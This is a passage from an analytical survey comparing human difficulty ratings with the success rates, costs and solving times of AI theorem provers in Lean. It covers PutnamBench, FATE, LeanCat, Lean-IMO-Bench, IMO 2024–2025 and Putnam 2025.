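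Logical Intelligence reported the perfect score itself. In *Aleph prover* (2026), the company says that it submitted the results to the PutnamBench team for verification on 25 August 2026 and that they were published the same day. It also says that, for the earlier score of 668, the team had thoroughly verified the company's corrections to faulty statements. Requena and colleagues independently name Aleph as the leader of the official leaderboard, but their paper predates the perfect score, and they note that no public paper or technical report describes the system in detail. When the first Aleph result came out, Jiang (2025), in *Aleph Prover by Logical Intelligence*, asked on the Lean community's forum whether any of its developers could answer questions, and the other participants had to guess how it worked.

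Breen and colleagues give only totals for Hilbert, Seed-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2, but a high enough total still implies a minimum success rate at the hardest positions. With the 2025 exam included, the Putnam had 256 problems at positions 5 and 6. At least 160 of them are in the benchmark, because it omits only 96 problems across all positions. A system that solved 581 of 672 problems failed on 91. Even if all 91 were at positions 5 and 6, it solved at least 69 of 160 problems there, or 43%. Ax-Prover's pass rate at the same positions was at most 6%. The same calculation gives no useful minimum for Hilbert, because its 198 failures could include every problem at positions 5 and 6 if the benchmark has 198 or fewer of them.

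### Cost as a measure of difficulty

Once a prover solves every problem, only the effort it spent can show which exam positions were harder. The most detailed public figures on this are for Aleph, because Logical Intelligence ran it several times with increasing spending limits and published the costs.

Aleph is a program that coordinates calls to other companies' reasoning models, including GPT-5.2. It breaks a problem into smaller statements, tries to prove each one in Lean, and revises the plan based on which ones it proves. A problem that needs many intermediate statements or several changes of plan therefore costs more.

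| Results published | Limit per problem | Problems tried | Solved | Total so far | Mean cost per solved problem | Mean proof length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $100 | 660 | 500 | 500 | $23 | 730 lines |
| December 2025 | $300 | 172 | 137 | 637 | $168 | 1,285 lines |
| January 2026 | $1,000 | 35 | 31 | 668 | $349 | 1,887 lines |
| August 2026 | $500 more | 4 | 4 | 672 | About $1,080 | About 5,300 lines |

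The first row comes from Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025), and the figures for the last four problems come from the difference between the January and August totals. Over the whole benchmark, the cost per problem ranged from $0.09 to $1,468.74, with a mean of $73.98. The 500 problems from the first run cost $11,669 of the $49,714 total, so the remaining quarter of the benchmark accounted for about three quarters of the cost.

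Costs like these contain more information than a single pass rate because they give the pass rate at every spending limit. F(b) is the share of problems that a prover solves for at most b dollars each. One could plot F separately for each exam position, or more simply compare the median cost at position 1 with the median at position 6. The median is better than the mean here because a few very expensive problems can dominate a mean.

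Aleph's rising total reflects more than F, however. According to Logical Intelligence, the second run also switched to more expensive models and included 12 new problems from the December 2025 Putnam. Twenty-eight problems became solvable only after Aleph had corrected their formal statements. These changes may explain why the success rate rose from 76% in the first run to 80% in the second and 89% in the third, even though each later run consisted mostly of problems the prover had already failed to solve.

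The bookkeeping also distorts the costs of individual problems. A problem that Aleph failed to solve in the first run but solved cheaply in the second has a recorded cost of more than $100, because the total includes the failed attempt. One that Aleph solved just before reaching the first limit may have a lower recorded cost, even though the successful run took more work. For problems with corrected statements, the company left out what it had spent before the correction. This is probably why the cheapest success in the third run cost only $9.37, when two failed runs would normally have added about $400.

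Even with perfect bookkeeping, the cost of one run is a noisy measure of a problem's difficulty. Suppose a prover works in many small rounds, and each round has the same small chance of completing the proof. If the mean cost over many repetitions would be m, the cost X of a single run follows approximately

$$P(X > x) = e^{-x/m}$$

With a mean of $50, one run in ten would cost less than about $5 and one in ten more than about $115. For two problems with mean costs m₁ and m₂, the probability that the first turns out more expensive in a single run of each is

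$$\frac{m_1}{m_1+m_2}$$

A problem that is actually three times as expensive as another would therefore look cheaper in a quarter of such comparisons. Real provers build on their earlier rounds, so their costs may vary less than this. The noise affects the median for each position, taken over roughly 110 problems, much less than it affects the ranking of individual problems. Repeated runs would also reduce the noise, but Logical Intelligence generally stopped after the first success.

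A problem can also take a prover a lot of effort because its proof is laborious to write in Lean, rather than hard to find. Axiom Math (2026), a company with its own prover, describes a problem whose proof was obvious on paper but took 518 minutes and 2,054 lines in Lean. Different measures of effort can also rank problems differently. In Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, problem A2 took more time than A1 or A3 but fewer tokens than either.

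Token use and dollar costs are even harder to compare between provers. In a single run, Requena and colleagues' agent solves 54.7% of PutnamBench and Hilbert solves 55.9%, but Requena and colleagues put the two budgets at 4.2 million and 1,880 million tokens per problem, respectively. A given number of tokens or dollars therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of difficulty. The order of the problems, from those that take the fewest tokens or dollars to those that take the most, could still be the same for two provers.

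Logical Intelligence's reports don't show whether Aleph's most expensive problems, or the last ones it solved, were mainly at positions 5 and 6. They don't list the 35 problems left after the second run or the four left after the third. They give costs as totals, means and extremes, and plot them against time and proof length but not against exam position. Proofs grew longer from run to run, which suggests that the later problems needed more work in Lean but doesn't show that people would have found them harder.

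A list of problem names and their costs would show whether difficulty for Aleph is related to the exam's order, because each name includes the problem's position. If the two were unrelated, about a third of the 35 problems left unsolved after the second run, or 12, should be at positions 5 and 6. Seventeen or more would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Problems with faulty statements would have to be analyzed separately, since they made up 12 of the 31 that Aleph solved in its third run and may have gone unsolved in earlier runs only because of those faults.

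## Problem sets graded by experts, within one subject and across subjects

Contests mix several branches of mathematics, so a contest tier or exam position compares problems of very different kinds. A few newer benchmarks each cover one subject, such as algebra, and their makers graded the problems by difficulty. Provers usually do worse at each higher grade. In some of these benchmarks, though, the grades depend partly on what AI systems could prove, so lower success rates at higher grades are almost guaranteed. Across subjects, human labels can be a very poor guide to provers' success rates. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved half of miniF2F's IMO problems with thousands of attempts at each, but it failed on three quarters of the opening exercises in an algebra textbook with one attempt at each.

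### Three grades of algebra

In *FATE*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) assembled three sets of problems about groups, rings, fields and related structures. FATE-M has 150 basic textbook exercises. FATE-H has 100 problems at the level of honours exams or graduate courses, and FATE-X has 100 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams or beyond.

Three problems about finite groups illustrate the grades. Each asks for a proof that certain groups are not simple, meaning they contain a normal subgroup other than the trivial one and the whole group. All three solutions use Sylow's theorems, which restrict how many subgroups of prime-power order a group can have. In the FATE-M problem, applying the theorems to one prime is enough. The FATE-H problem requires applying them to every prime that divides the group's order, then counting elements to reach a contradiction. In the FATE-X problem, counting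 leaves several cases unresolved, so the solver has to identify a new subgroup and apply the theorems again to it.

Nearly twenty postdocs and PhDs in pure algebra spent four days collecting 400 candidate problems and dividing them equally between the two upper grades, FATE-H and FATE-X. Lean specialists then formalized 100 from each. Jiang and colleagues also tested their grades on people, which most makers of difficulty labels don't do. Doctoral students and postdocs in algebra each had two and a half hours to solve five problems written in ordinary language. They solved 73% of the FATE-H problems and 21% of the FATE-X problems. Ten professors also judged a sample drawn mostly from FATE-X. Seven placed it at or above the level of a qualifying exam, and three at the level of an excellent undergraduate.

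The first provers did far worse than these participants. With 64 attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had the best results of the eight systems tested, and no system proved any FATE-X problem. Later systems improved quickly. Seed-Prover 1.5 proved 80% of FATE-H and 33% of FATE-X, and the simple agent built by Requena and colleagues came close. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models Lean tools and kept each one working on a problem until it succeeded or reached a spending limit. With GPT-5.6 Sol, their system proved 90 of the 100 FATE-X problems.

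| Solver | FATE-M | FATE-H | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral students and postdocs, in prose | – | 73% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1, in prose | 95% | 71% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, in Lean | 63% | 3% | 0% |
| Requena and colleagues' agent, in Lean | 98% | 66% | 24% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, in Lean | – | 80% | 33% |
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, in Lean | – | – | 43% |
| h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol, in Lean | – | – | 90% |

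Every system with results at more than one grade did worse at the higher grade, but the steepest drop moved. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2, it was the 60 points between FATE-M and FATE-H. For Requena and colleagues' agent, it was the 42 points between FATE-H and FATE-X. Because gaps in percentage points shrink near 0% and 100%, the odds ratio is a better way to compare gradients between strong and weak provers. If a solver's success rates are p_H on FATE-H and p_X on FATE-X, it is

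$$\frac{p_H/(1-p_H)}{p_X/(1-p_X)}$$

This comes to about 10 for the human participants, 8 for Seed-Prover 1.5 and 6 for Requena and colleagues' agent. The 95% intervals for the two provers, roughly 4 to 15 and 3 to 11, both include the human value. So the increase in difficulty from graduate to doctoral problems seems to have been about as large for these provers as for people.

In the 2025 tests, writing Lean was a much bigger obstacle than the algebra. DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose reasoning model, worked out each proof in prose before translating it into Lean. Experts judged 71 of its FATE-H arguments and 33 of its FATE-X arguments correct on the first attempt, yet none of its Lean proofs passed at either grade, even with 64 attempts. For 70 of the 71 correct FATE-H arguments, the Lean code used a theorem that doesn't exist or misused a real one. R1's success in prose therefore roughly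 followed the human difficulty grades, but this pattern wasn't visible in its Lean scores, which were zero at both grades.

FATE-X differs from FATE-H in more than difficulty. Abstract algebra accounts for 66 of the FATE-H problems but only 32 of the FATE-X problems, and the rest of each set is mostly commutative algebra. 38% of the FATE-X problems also need definitions that Mathlib lacks, on average 2.4 per problem. The makers supply these definitions, but the prover has to work out their basic properties before it can use them. Human participants writing in prose could cite those properties as known facts.

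### Olympiad problems in two grades

*LEAP* introduces Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of 60 problems that a panel of mathematicians and IMO medallists had vetted. The 30 Basic problems range from below IMO level to medium IMO difficulty, and the 30 Advanced problems go up to the hardest IMO level. Lean experts translated all of them by hand.

LEAP, the prover the paper is named after, runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It breaks a problem into lemmas and stores them in a shared graph, so a lemma proved for one plan is available to others. In results from June 2026, with two runs per problem, LEAP solved 83.3% of the Basic set and 56.7% of the Advanced set. The next table converts the percentages for LEAP and two competitors, Numina-Lean-Agent and Aristotle, into numbers of problems. Numina-Lean-Agent is a general coding agent, running here on Claude Opus 4.5, and Aristotle is a specialised system.

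| Prover and set | Algebra | Combinatorics | Number theory | Geometry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, Basic | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 6 | 25 of 30 |
| LEAP, Advanced | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 8 | 17 of 30 |
| Numina, Basic | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 1 of 6 | 23 of 30 |
| Numina, Advanced | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 8 | 13 of 30 |
| Aristotle, Basic | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 6 | 23 of 30 |
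| Aristotle, Advanced | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 30 |

LEAP solved eight fewer Advanced problems than Basic ones, and combinatorics accounts for six of the eight. The other two come from the mix of subjects. LEAP solved every number theory problem, but the Advanced set has two fewer of them and two more geometry problems, which are almost impossible to solve in Lean without special tools. The drop in combinatorics is unlikely to be chance, even with only eight combinatorics problems per set (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.007).

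In algebra, LEAP and Numina each had the same success rate across the panel's grades, but Aristotle solved half as many Advanced problems as Basic ones. A version of LEAP without the shared lemmas also did worse on harder problems, falling from 100% to 75% in algebra and from 100% to 67% in number theory. Each group has at most eight problems, so one problem shifts these rates by at least 12 points. Still, the results suggest that a prover's design can determine whether its score falls on harder problems within a subject.

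### Grades that depend on what AI systems can prove

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *LeanCat*, graded 100 theorems of category theory, an abstract subject that studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. Claude Opus 4.5, with four attempts each, proved 55% of the 20 easy theorems, 2.5% of the 40 medium ones and none of the 40 in the high grade. This looks like a very steep gradient, but half of each theorem's difficulty score came from five language models, including Claude Opus 4.5. That half is

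$$\max(0,\ 10 - 2N_{\text{proof}} - 0.5N_{\text{stmt}})$$

where N_proof is the number of models that proved the theorem and N_stmt the number that stated it correctly in Lean but failed to prove it. Two mathematicians rated each theorem from 1 to 10, and their ratings supply the other half. A combined score of at most 5.54 means easy, and at least 7.8 means high.

Suppose the mathematicians rate a theorem 6. If all five models prove it, the combined score is 3 and the theorem is easy. If no model can even state it, the score is 8 and the theorem is in the high grade. A theorem that three models proved can't reach the high grade, because even a human rating of 10 would give it a score of only 7.

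Xu and colleagues take the models' falling success rates as confirmation of their grades, but the same models helped set those grades. Comparing the results with the mathematicians' ratings alone would be a fairer test. Xu and colleagues also say that FATE combined expert judgement with feedback from models. If so, some of the same criticism applies to FATE, though its test on human participants independently supports its two upper grades.

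Breen and colleagues ran Ax-Prover and three other systems on three more problem sets with easier and harder groups. Each system had one attempt per problem, except that Kimina's figures on NuminaMath-LEAN come from its training, where it averaged 68 attempts. Ax-Prover's single attempt could include up to 200 calls to Claude Sonnet 4. The last column shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4 working alone, without Lean tools.

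| Set | Group | Ax-Prover | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Kimina | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook algebra | Easy | 72% | 26% | 12% | 10% |
| | Intermediate | 56% | 22% | 14% | 6% |
| Quantum theorems | Easy | 100% | 88% | 72% | 54% |
| | Intermediate | 92% | 48% | 34% | 18% |
| NuminaMath-LEAN | Solved by Kimina | 81% | 48% | 100% | 7% |
| | Solved by people, not Kimina | 47% | 14% | 0% | 8% |
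| | No proof recorded | 26% | 18% | 0% | 1% |

Success rates on the quantum theorems fell steeply with difficulty for every system except Ax-Prover, which proved nearly all of them. But Breen and colleagues graded difficulty by the length of the Lean proof. Easy theorems take 1 to 10 lines, often with standard tactics, and intermediate ones take 10 to 50. A longer proof gives a prover more chances to make a mistake, whether or not a physicist would find the theorem harder. If a prover has the same independent chance of getting each line right, and succeeds on 88% of five-line proofs, it should succeed on 0.88⁶, or about 46%, of thirty-line proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 48% of the intermediate theorems, so length alone could account for its whole drop. For Kimina and Sonnet, the same calculation predicts a steeper fall than Breen and colleagues found.

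The overall scores that Breen and colleagues report for the quantum set don't match the scores by grade. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's total of 61% is possible only if about a third of the theorems are easy, but Kimina's total of 57% is possible only if about 60% of them are. At least one of the figures must be wrong, though a drop as large as 40 points between grades would probably remain after a correction.

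NuminaMath-LEAN is a collection of about 104,000 competition problems. They are grouped by whether Kimina or a person had found a proof, so the groups aren't human difficulty labels. Kimina's scores of 100%, 0% and 0% follow from how the groups were defined. The other columns are more useful because they show whether other provers also failed on the problems Kimina hadn't solved. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 48% of the problems that Kimina had solved and 14% to 18% of the rest. It did slightly better on problems with no recorded proof than on those that people had proved, even though Breen and colleagues regard the unproved ones as the hardest.

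### Opening exercises that defeat contest provers

Breen and colleagues took the algebra problems from a standard university textbook by Dummit and Foote, with 50 easy exercises from chapter 1.1 and 50 intermediate ones from chapters 1.2 to 2.5. The difficulty grades follow the order of the book, and nobody rated the individual exercises.

This order had little visible effect on the specialised provers. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 13 of the easy exercises and 11 of the intermediate ones, and Kimina solved 6 and 7. Ax-Prover solved 36 and 28, but a gap this large would occur about 15% of the time even if the two groups were equally hard. With so few successes, a modest effect of difficulty could also have gone unnoticed.

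The low scores on the easy exercises are more surprising. One problem in the set concerns the symmetries of a regular polygon, where r is a rotation and s a reflection. It asks for a proof that every element of the form srⁱ has order 2, meaning that it is not the identity but its square is. Since rⁱs = sr⁻ⁱ, the main step fits on one line:

$$(sr^i)(sr^i) = s(r^i s)r^i = s(sr^{-i})r^i = s^2 = 1$$

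With one attempt per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 26% of the easy exercises but 61.9% of miniF2F. Most students would expect to do better on the exercises. The same prover solved only 7% of PutnamBench, with 1,024 attempts per problem, so the reversal doesn't extend to every contest. Ax-Prover did better on the textbook than on the Putnam, as a student would.

The labels are part of the explanation. A textbook's first exercises are easy for someone who has just read the definitions, while contest problems need clever arguments about familiar objects. The label "easy" therefore reflects a reader's progress through one book and was not meant for comparisons with an olympiad. Even within advanced mathematics, problems with similar labels can differ widely in difficulty. Moalla and colleagues tested their system on FormalQualBench, 23 theorems at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam.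 GPT-5.6 Sol proved 14 of them, or 61% (95% interval 41–78%), compared with 90% of FATE-X (83–94%), although FATE-X is supposed to be at least as hard.

### Possible causes of the reversal

Some of the gap comes from the test conditions. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 63% of FATE-M, another set of basic algebra exercises, with 64 attempts per problem, and 82.4% of miniF2F with 32. With many attempts, the gap between school contests and textbook algebra was about 20 points, compared with 38 points when the prover had one attempt at each of Breen and colleagues' 100 exercises. Those exercises were also translated into Lean automatically, so some statements may be faulty. Faulty statements can't explain most of the failures, though, because Ax-Prover proved 64 of the exercises, including at least 40 that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 missed.

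Breen and colleagues suggest that Mathlib covers only a small part of abstract algebra and that the specialised provers saw little of the subject in training. The claim about coverage is doubtful for opening exercises, since Jiang and colleagues describe algebra as the most developed part of Mathlib. The quantum results are also evidence against coverage as the main cause. Mathlib has no definitions of observables or density matrices, so every file had to supply its own, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2 still proved 88% of the easy quantum theorems. The comparison is imperfect because the quantum proofs were short by design.

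Coverage probably mattered to earlier provers at the doctoral level, but it is no longer a serious barrier for the strongest ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on ten FATE-X problems in Moalla and colleagues' tests. Even if all ten were among the 38 problems that need new definitions, it still proved the other 28.

A prover can also fail because it gets Mathlib's contents or theorem names wrong. Jiang and colleagues examined 39 FATE-H problems on which DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had found a correct argument in prose. In 35 of them, its Lean code used theorems or definitions that didn't exist, or used real ones incorrectly.

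An experiment in *LeanSearch v2* (2026), a study of a search engine for Mathlib, gives direct evidence that finding the right theorems helps models solve problems. Without search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 4 of the 100 FATE-H problems. It solved 14 with ordinary search and 20 with a version that first sketched a proof and then looked for the theorems the sketch needed. Kimi K2, a weaker model, solved 1, 8 and 12 under the same three conditions. Each comparison used the same model throughout, so the improvement must come from the information the model received.

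Recent systems rely on looking things up for contest problems as well as for advanced algebra. When Moalla and colleagues removed the tools for searching Mathlib, inspecting definitions and testing fragments of proofs, the number of FATE-X algebra problems solved fell from 63 to 49, and the number solved in a sample of 100 Putnam problems fell from 69 to 49. The need to look things up therefore can't by itself explain a difference between the subjects.

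The role of training is harder to test. Ax-Prover's large lead in algebra is weak evidence, because Ax-Prover had Lean tools and many rounds of correction. A better comparison is between DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Claude Sonnet 4, each writing one proof without feedback. The odds of success were about seven times as high for DeepSeek's prover as for Sonnet on NuminaMath-LEAN, but less than four times as high on textbook algebra. The advantage would shrink in this way if training on contest problems helped mainly with contest problems, but Sonnet solved only eight algebra exercises, so the difference could be chance. Despite its specialised training, DeepSeek's prover also scored higher in algebra than OpenAI's general-purpose o3, with 63% on FATE-M against 51%.

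Poor knowledge of the library is therefore the cause of failures in algebra best supported by experiments, though they don't show that it fully explains the reversal. The training distribution is also a plausible explanation, but it has barely been tested.

### Agreement within families, disagreement across them

Human and machine difficulty can agree within every subject but disagree when the subjects are pooled. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) found this pattern with simple puzzles. The study tested general-purpose AI models, not formal provers, so it shows that the pattern is possible but not that it occurs in Lean.

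Wang and colleagues' main set had 20 puzzles from each of five families: arithmetic, mazes, placing rooks on a board, Minesweeper and Sudoku. People recruited online solved them, as did GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both groups solved the puzzles reliably, so success rates could not measure difficulty. Wang and colleagues instead used the logarithms of the median time people took to answer correctly and the median number of reasoning tokens in the models' valid answers.

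Within a family of puzzles, people and models largely agreed about which puzzles took more effort. The average correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.72, about the same as those between models (0.60 to 0.72). Across all 100 puzzles, the correlations between people and models ranged from −0.51 to −0.32, while those between models rose to 0.76–0.88. The arithmetic puzzles took people the most effort and every model the least. The mazes took the models the most effort but took people less effort than average.

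With families of equal size, the covariance between human effort h and model effort m splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(h,m) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{f=1}^{5}\operatorname{Cov}_f(h,m) + \operatorname{Cov}(\bar h_f,\bar m_f)$$

The sum averages the covariances within the families, and the last term compares the families' mean efforts. If the last term is negative and large enough, the overall correlation is negative even when efforts correlate positively within each family. Suppose three arithmetic puzzles have efforts of 8, 9 and 10 for people and 1, 2 and 3 for a model, while three mazes have efforts of 1, 2 and 3 for people and 8, 9 and 10 for the model. The correlation is 1 within each family but about −0.9 over all six puzzles.

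The results for provers are compatible with a milder version of this pattern. FATE's grades predict success within algebra, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2's results on textbook exercises and school contests reverse the order people would expect. Measuring the effect for provers would require each problem's results, its subject, and a human difficulty rating on a common scale. A weak correlation over a mixed set, such as the 0.354 for language models on HARP, can arise because human ratings predict model success poorly in every subject, or because they predict it well within each subject but different subjects are hard for models than for people.

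## Contests with known human results: IMO 2024, IMO 2025 and Putnam 2025

Some developers have run their provers on a contest during the exam or within days of it, before solutions could enter the training data. Contest organisers also publish people's scores, so human difficulty can be measured as well as predicted. The samples are small, because the IMO has six problems a year and the Putnam has twelve. In the three best-documented contests, provers' successes and solving times matched human difficulty only loosely, and provers had the most trouble with combinatorics.

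### IMO 2024

In July 2024, Google DeepMind unofficially attempted that year's IMO with two systems, AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2, which handles only geometry. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the conditions. People translated the problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof then had to find each answer as well as prove it, whereas miniF2F's formal statements include the answer. During the contest, it also kept training on variations of the problems that it had generated itself, until it found a full solution. The two systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days over the others, far longer than contestants had.

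The table compares the provers' results with the official IMO scores of India's six contestants, who finished fourth as a team. These contestants were much stronger than average, so their scores are a better guide to how the problems rank in difficulty than to how hard each one was for contestants overall.

| Problem | Subject | India's points, out of 42 | Indian contestants with full marks | AI result |
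|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Algebra | 42 | 6 | AlphaProof solved it |
| P2 | Number theory | 34 | 4 | AlphaProof solved it |
| P3 | Combinatorics | 11 | 0 | Unsolved |
| P4 | Geometry | 42 | 6 | AlphaGeometry 2 solved it in 19 seconds |
| P5 | Combinatorics | 28 | 4 | Unsolved |
| P6 | Algebra | 10 | 0 | AlphaProof solved it |

At IMO 2024, AlphaProof solved P6, which only five of the 609 contestants solved, but failed on P5, for which four of the six members of the Indian team got full marks. This is the only clear case of AlphaProof solving a harder problem while missing an easier one. The Indian team found P3, which AlphaProof also missed, about as hard as P6. They found P1 and P2, which AlphaProof solved, easier than either P3 or P5.

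Both missed problems were in combinatorics. Two failures chosen at random from the five non-geometry problems would both be in combinatorics one time in ten, so this contest alone is weak evidence that AlphaProof is especially weak in that area. The total of 28 points, including seven for geometry, was one short of a gold medal, which 58 contestants won. A human with that score would usually have earned it differently, with full marks on the easier problems and little or nothing on P6.

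### IMO 2025

A year later, ByteDance entered Seed-Prover by invitation, again with problem statements that people had formalized. The system has three settings with increasing effort (ByteDance Seed, 2025). The light setting revises a proof up to eight times using Lean's error messages, which usually takes less than an hour. The medium setting also works separately on the difficult lemmas inside a proof and can run for days. In the heavy setting, the system generates conjectures about the problem and tries to prove or refute them. It can build up thousands of proved facts this way and uses the most valuable ones in the final proof.

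The successor system made another attempt in December. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Jiangjie Chen, Wenxiang Chen, Jiacheng Du and colleagues, 2025) reports its solving times with a budget of up to 20 H20 chip-days per problem, spread over many chips run in parallel.

| Problem | Subject | Intended difficulty | Seed-Prover, July 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Combinatorics | Easiest pair | Proved four days after the contest run, 4,000 lines | 16.5 hours |
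| P2 | Geometry | Middle pair | 2 seconds, by a geometry engine | 0.01 hours, by a geometry engine |
| P3 | Number theory | Hardest pair | 3 days, heavy setting, 2,000 lines | 5 hours |
| P4 | Number theory | Easiest pair | 3 days, heavy setting, 4,000 lines | 8 hours |
| P5 | Combinatorics and algebra | Middle pair | Within a day, medium setting | 1 hour |
| P6 | Combinatorics | Hardest pair | Unsolved | Unsolved |

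The systems' order of difficulty differs greatly from the one the exam's setters intended. Leaving geometry aside, P5 was the easiest problem for both systems, and P1 took the longest of those they solved. P4, the other problem in an easy position, took Seed-Prover 1.5 longer than P3 did. If P6, which it did not solve, is ranked as the slowest, Spearman's correlation between intended difficulty and Seed-Prover 1.5's solving time over the five non-geometry problems is zero. The failure on P6 agrees with the intended order, but the times for the other four problems correlate negatively with it.

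Seed-Prover's results at different settings support a similar conclusion. It solved problem 6 of IMO 2003 at the medium setting, although that problem rates 35M on Chen's scale, well above what is usual for an easy position such as problem 4. It needed the heavy setting for problem 4 of IMO 2025.

Zheng (2025) opened a discussion of these results, *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours*, on Lean's community forum. There, Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the problems for IMO 2024, pointed out that three of the five solving times were longer than the 4.5 hours contestants have for three problems. He also argued that P2 doesn't belong in a comparison of Lean provers, because the geometry engine's solution isn't a Lean proof.

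During the official three days, Seed-Prover scored 30 points, equivalent to a silver medal. It got two points on P1 for a correct construction, full marks on P2 to P5 and nothing on P6. Its success rate on these new problems was roughly in line with its rate on older ones, as *Seed-Prover* reports proofs of 121 out of 155 past IMO problems, or 78%. Six new problems are too few to detect an advantage from leaked solutions unless it is very large. For Seed-Prover 1.5, the IMO is a less secure test than the Putnam, because IMO solutions had been public for five months when its results appeared.

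Other systems also failed to solve P6. *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (January 2026), by Axiom, the company behind AxiomProver, still described it as the only unsolved problem of that IMO.

### Putnam 2025: human scores and AxiomProver's effort

The Putnam of 6 December 2025 allows a more detailed comparison because AxiomProver's developers published how much effort each problem took. They received the problems from an official proctor as each session began. AxiomProver solved eight of the twelve problems before the exam ended and the other four (A5, A6, B4 and B6) over the following days.

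The exam was very hard for people. The top score was 110 out of 120, the average about 10 and the median 2, according to *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which runs the contest. MAA's *Announcement of Winners* (2026) gives the scores on each problem for the 507 highest-ranked participants. In the next table, a solver is any of these participants who got at least 8 of the 10 points on a problem. The exact cut-off hardly matters, because only 15 of the 6,084 scores are from 4 to 7. AxiomProver's figures come from Axiom Math. Rank 1 means the most human solvers or the shortest time.

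| Problem | Human solvers, of 507 | Human rank | AxiomProver's minutes | Time rank | Tokens | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 441 | 2 | 110 | 4 | 7M | 652 |
| A2 | 296 | 4 | 185 | 7 | 6M | 556 |
| A3 | 144 | 6 | 165 | 6 | 8M | 1,333 |
| A4 | 9 | 12 | 107 | 3 | 8M | 960 |
| A5 | 24 | 9 | 518 | 12 | 9.1M | 2,054 |
| A6 | 10 | 11 | 259 | 8 | 16M | 588 |
| B1 | 471 | 1 | 270 | 9 | 7M | 1,386 |
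| B2 | 290 | 5 | 65 | 2 | 2M | 417 |
| B3 | 387 | 3 | 43 | 1 | 2.9M | 340 |
| B4 | 42 | 7 | 112 | 5 | 249K | 1,061 |
| B5 | 23 | 10 | 354 | 10 | 18M | 1,495 |
| B6 | 25 | 8 | 494 | 11 | 21M | 1,019 |

More than 3,800 participants ranked below the top 507, and none scored more than 29 points. Many probably solved A1 or B1, so the counts understate how much easier those two problems were. Including everyone would be less likely to change the order of the problems much, although the counts for the hardest ones are so close that a few more solvers could change their order.

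The setters predicted difficulty well. The correlation between a problem's position in the exam and its number of solvers is 0.85. The main surprise was A4, which had the fewest solvers of any problem despite being fourth in its session.

Spearman's correlation measures how well AxiomProver's times match the human order. For each problem, let d be the difference between its two ranks. With n problems and no ties,

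$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For A1, d is 2 − 4 = −2, which contributes 4 to the sum. A4 contributes 81 and B1 contributes 64. The total over the twelve problems is 202, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 202}{12 \times 143} \approx 0.29$$

Problems that fewer people solved therefore tended to take AxiomProver longer, but the relationship is weak. With only twelve problems, it is also very uncertain. An approximate 95% interval comes from Fisher's transformation, which turns a correlation into a quantity with a nearly constant standard error:

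$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}\rho \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

The interval around the correlation of 0.29 runs from about −0.34 to 0.74, so the true relationship could be fairly strong, absent or slightly reversed. If the two orders were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 35% of the time. The interval would exclude zero only if a correlation of 0.29 held over about 45 problems, or almost four Putnam exams.

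The result also depends on how one measures effort. The correlation with human rank is 0.27 for proof length and 0.59 for tokens, and the token figure is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Tokens may reflect the amount of reasoning better than minutes do, because a system's agents can work in parallel. But tokens are only one of three measures tried on the same twelve problems, so the higher correlation deserves some suspicion. The token count for B4 also looks odd, since 249,000 is very low by the standards of this data for a proof of more than a thousand lines. Leaving B4 out would raise the token correlation slightly.

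### Other provers on the same problems

Numina-Lean-Agent also solved all twelve Putnam problems. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the system's times with those of Seed-Prover 1.5, which solved eleven, and Aristotle, which solved ten. *LEAP* reports a third perfect score. The next table lists the problems from most to fewest human solvers.

| Problem | Human solvers | Numina-Lean-Agent | LEAP | Seed-Prover 1.5 | Aristotle |
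|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 471 | 55 min | 113 min | 540 min | 150 min |
| A1 | 441 | 97 | 13 | 60 | 30 |
| B3 | 387 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| A2 | 296 | 30 | 59 | 30 | 60 |
| B2 | 290 | 142 | 33 | 360 | 25 |
| A3 | 144 | 44 | 34 | 120 | 30 |
| B4 | 42 | 308 | 61 | 120 | Unsolved |
| B6 | 25 | 797 | 105 | 180 | 180 |
| A5 | 24 | 2,040 | 122 | Unsolved | Unsolved |
| B5 | 23 | 88 | 61 | 240 | 420 |
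| A6 | 10 | 89 | 90 | 240 | 60 |
| A4 | 9 | 169 | 61 | 240 | 180 |
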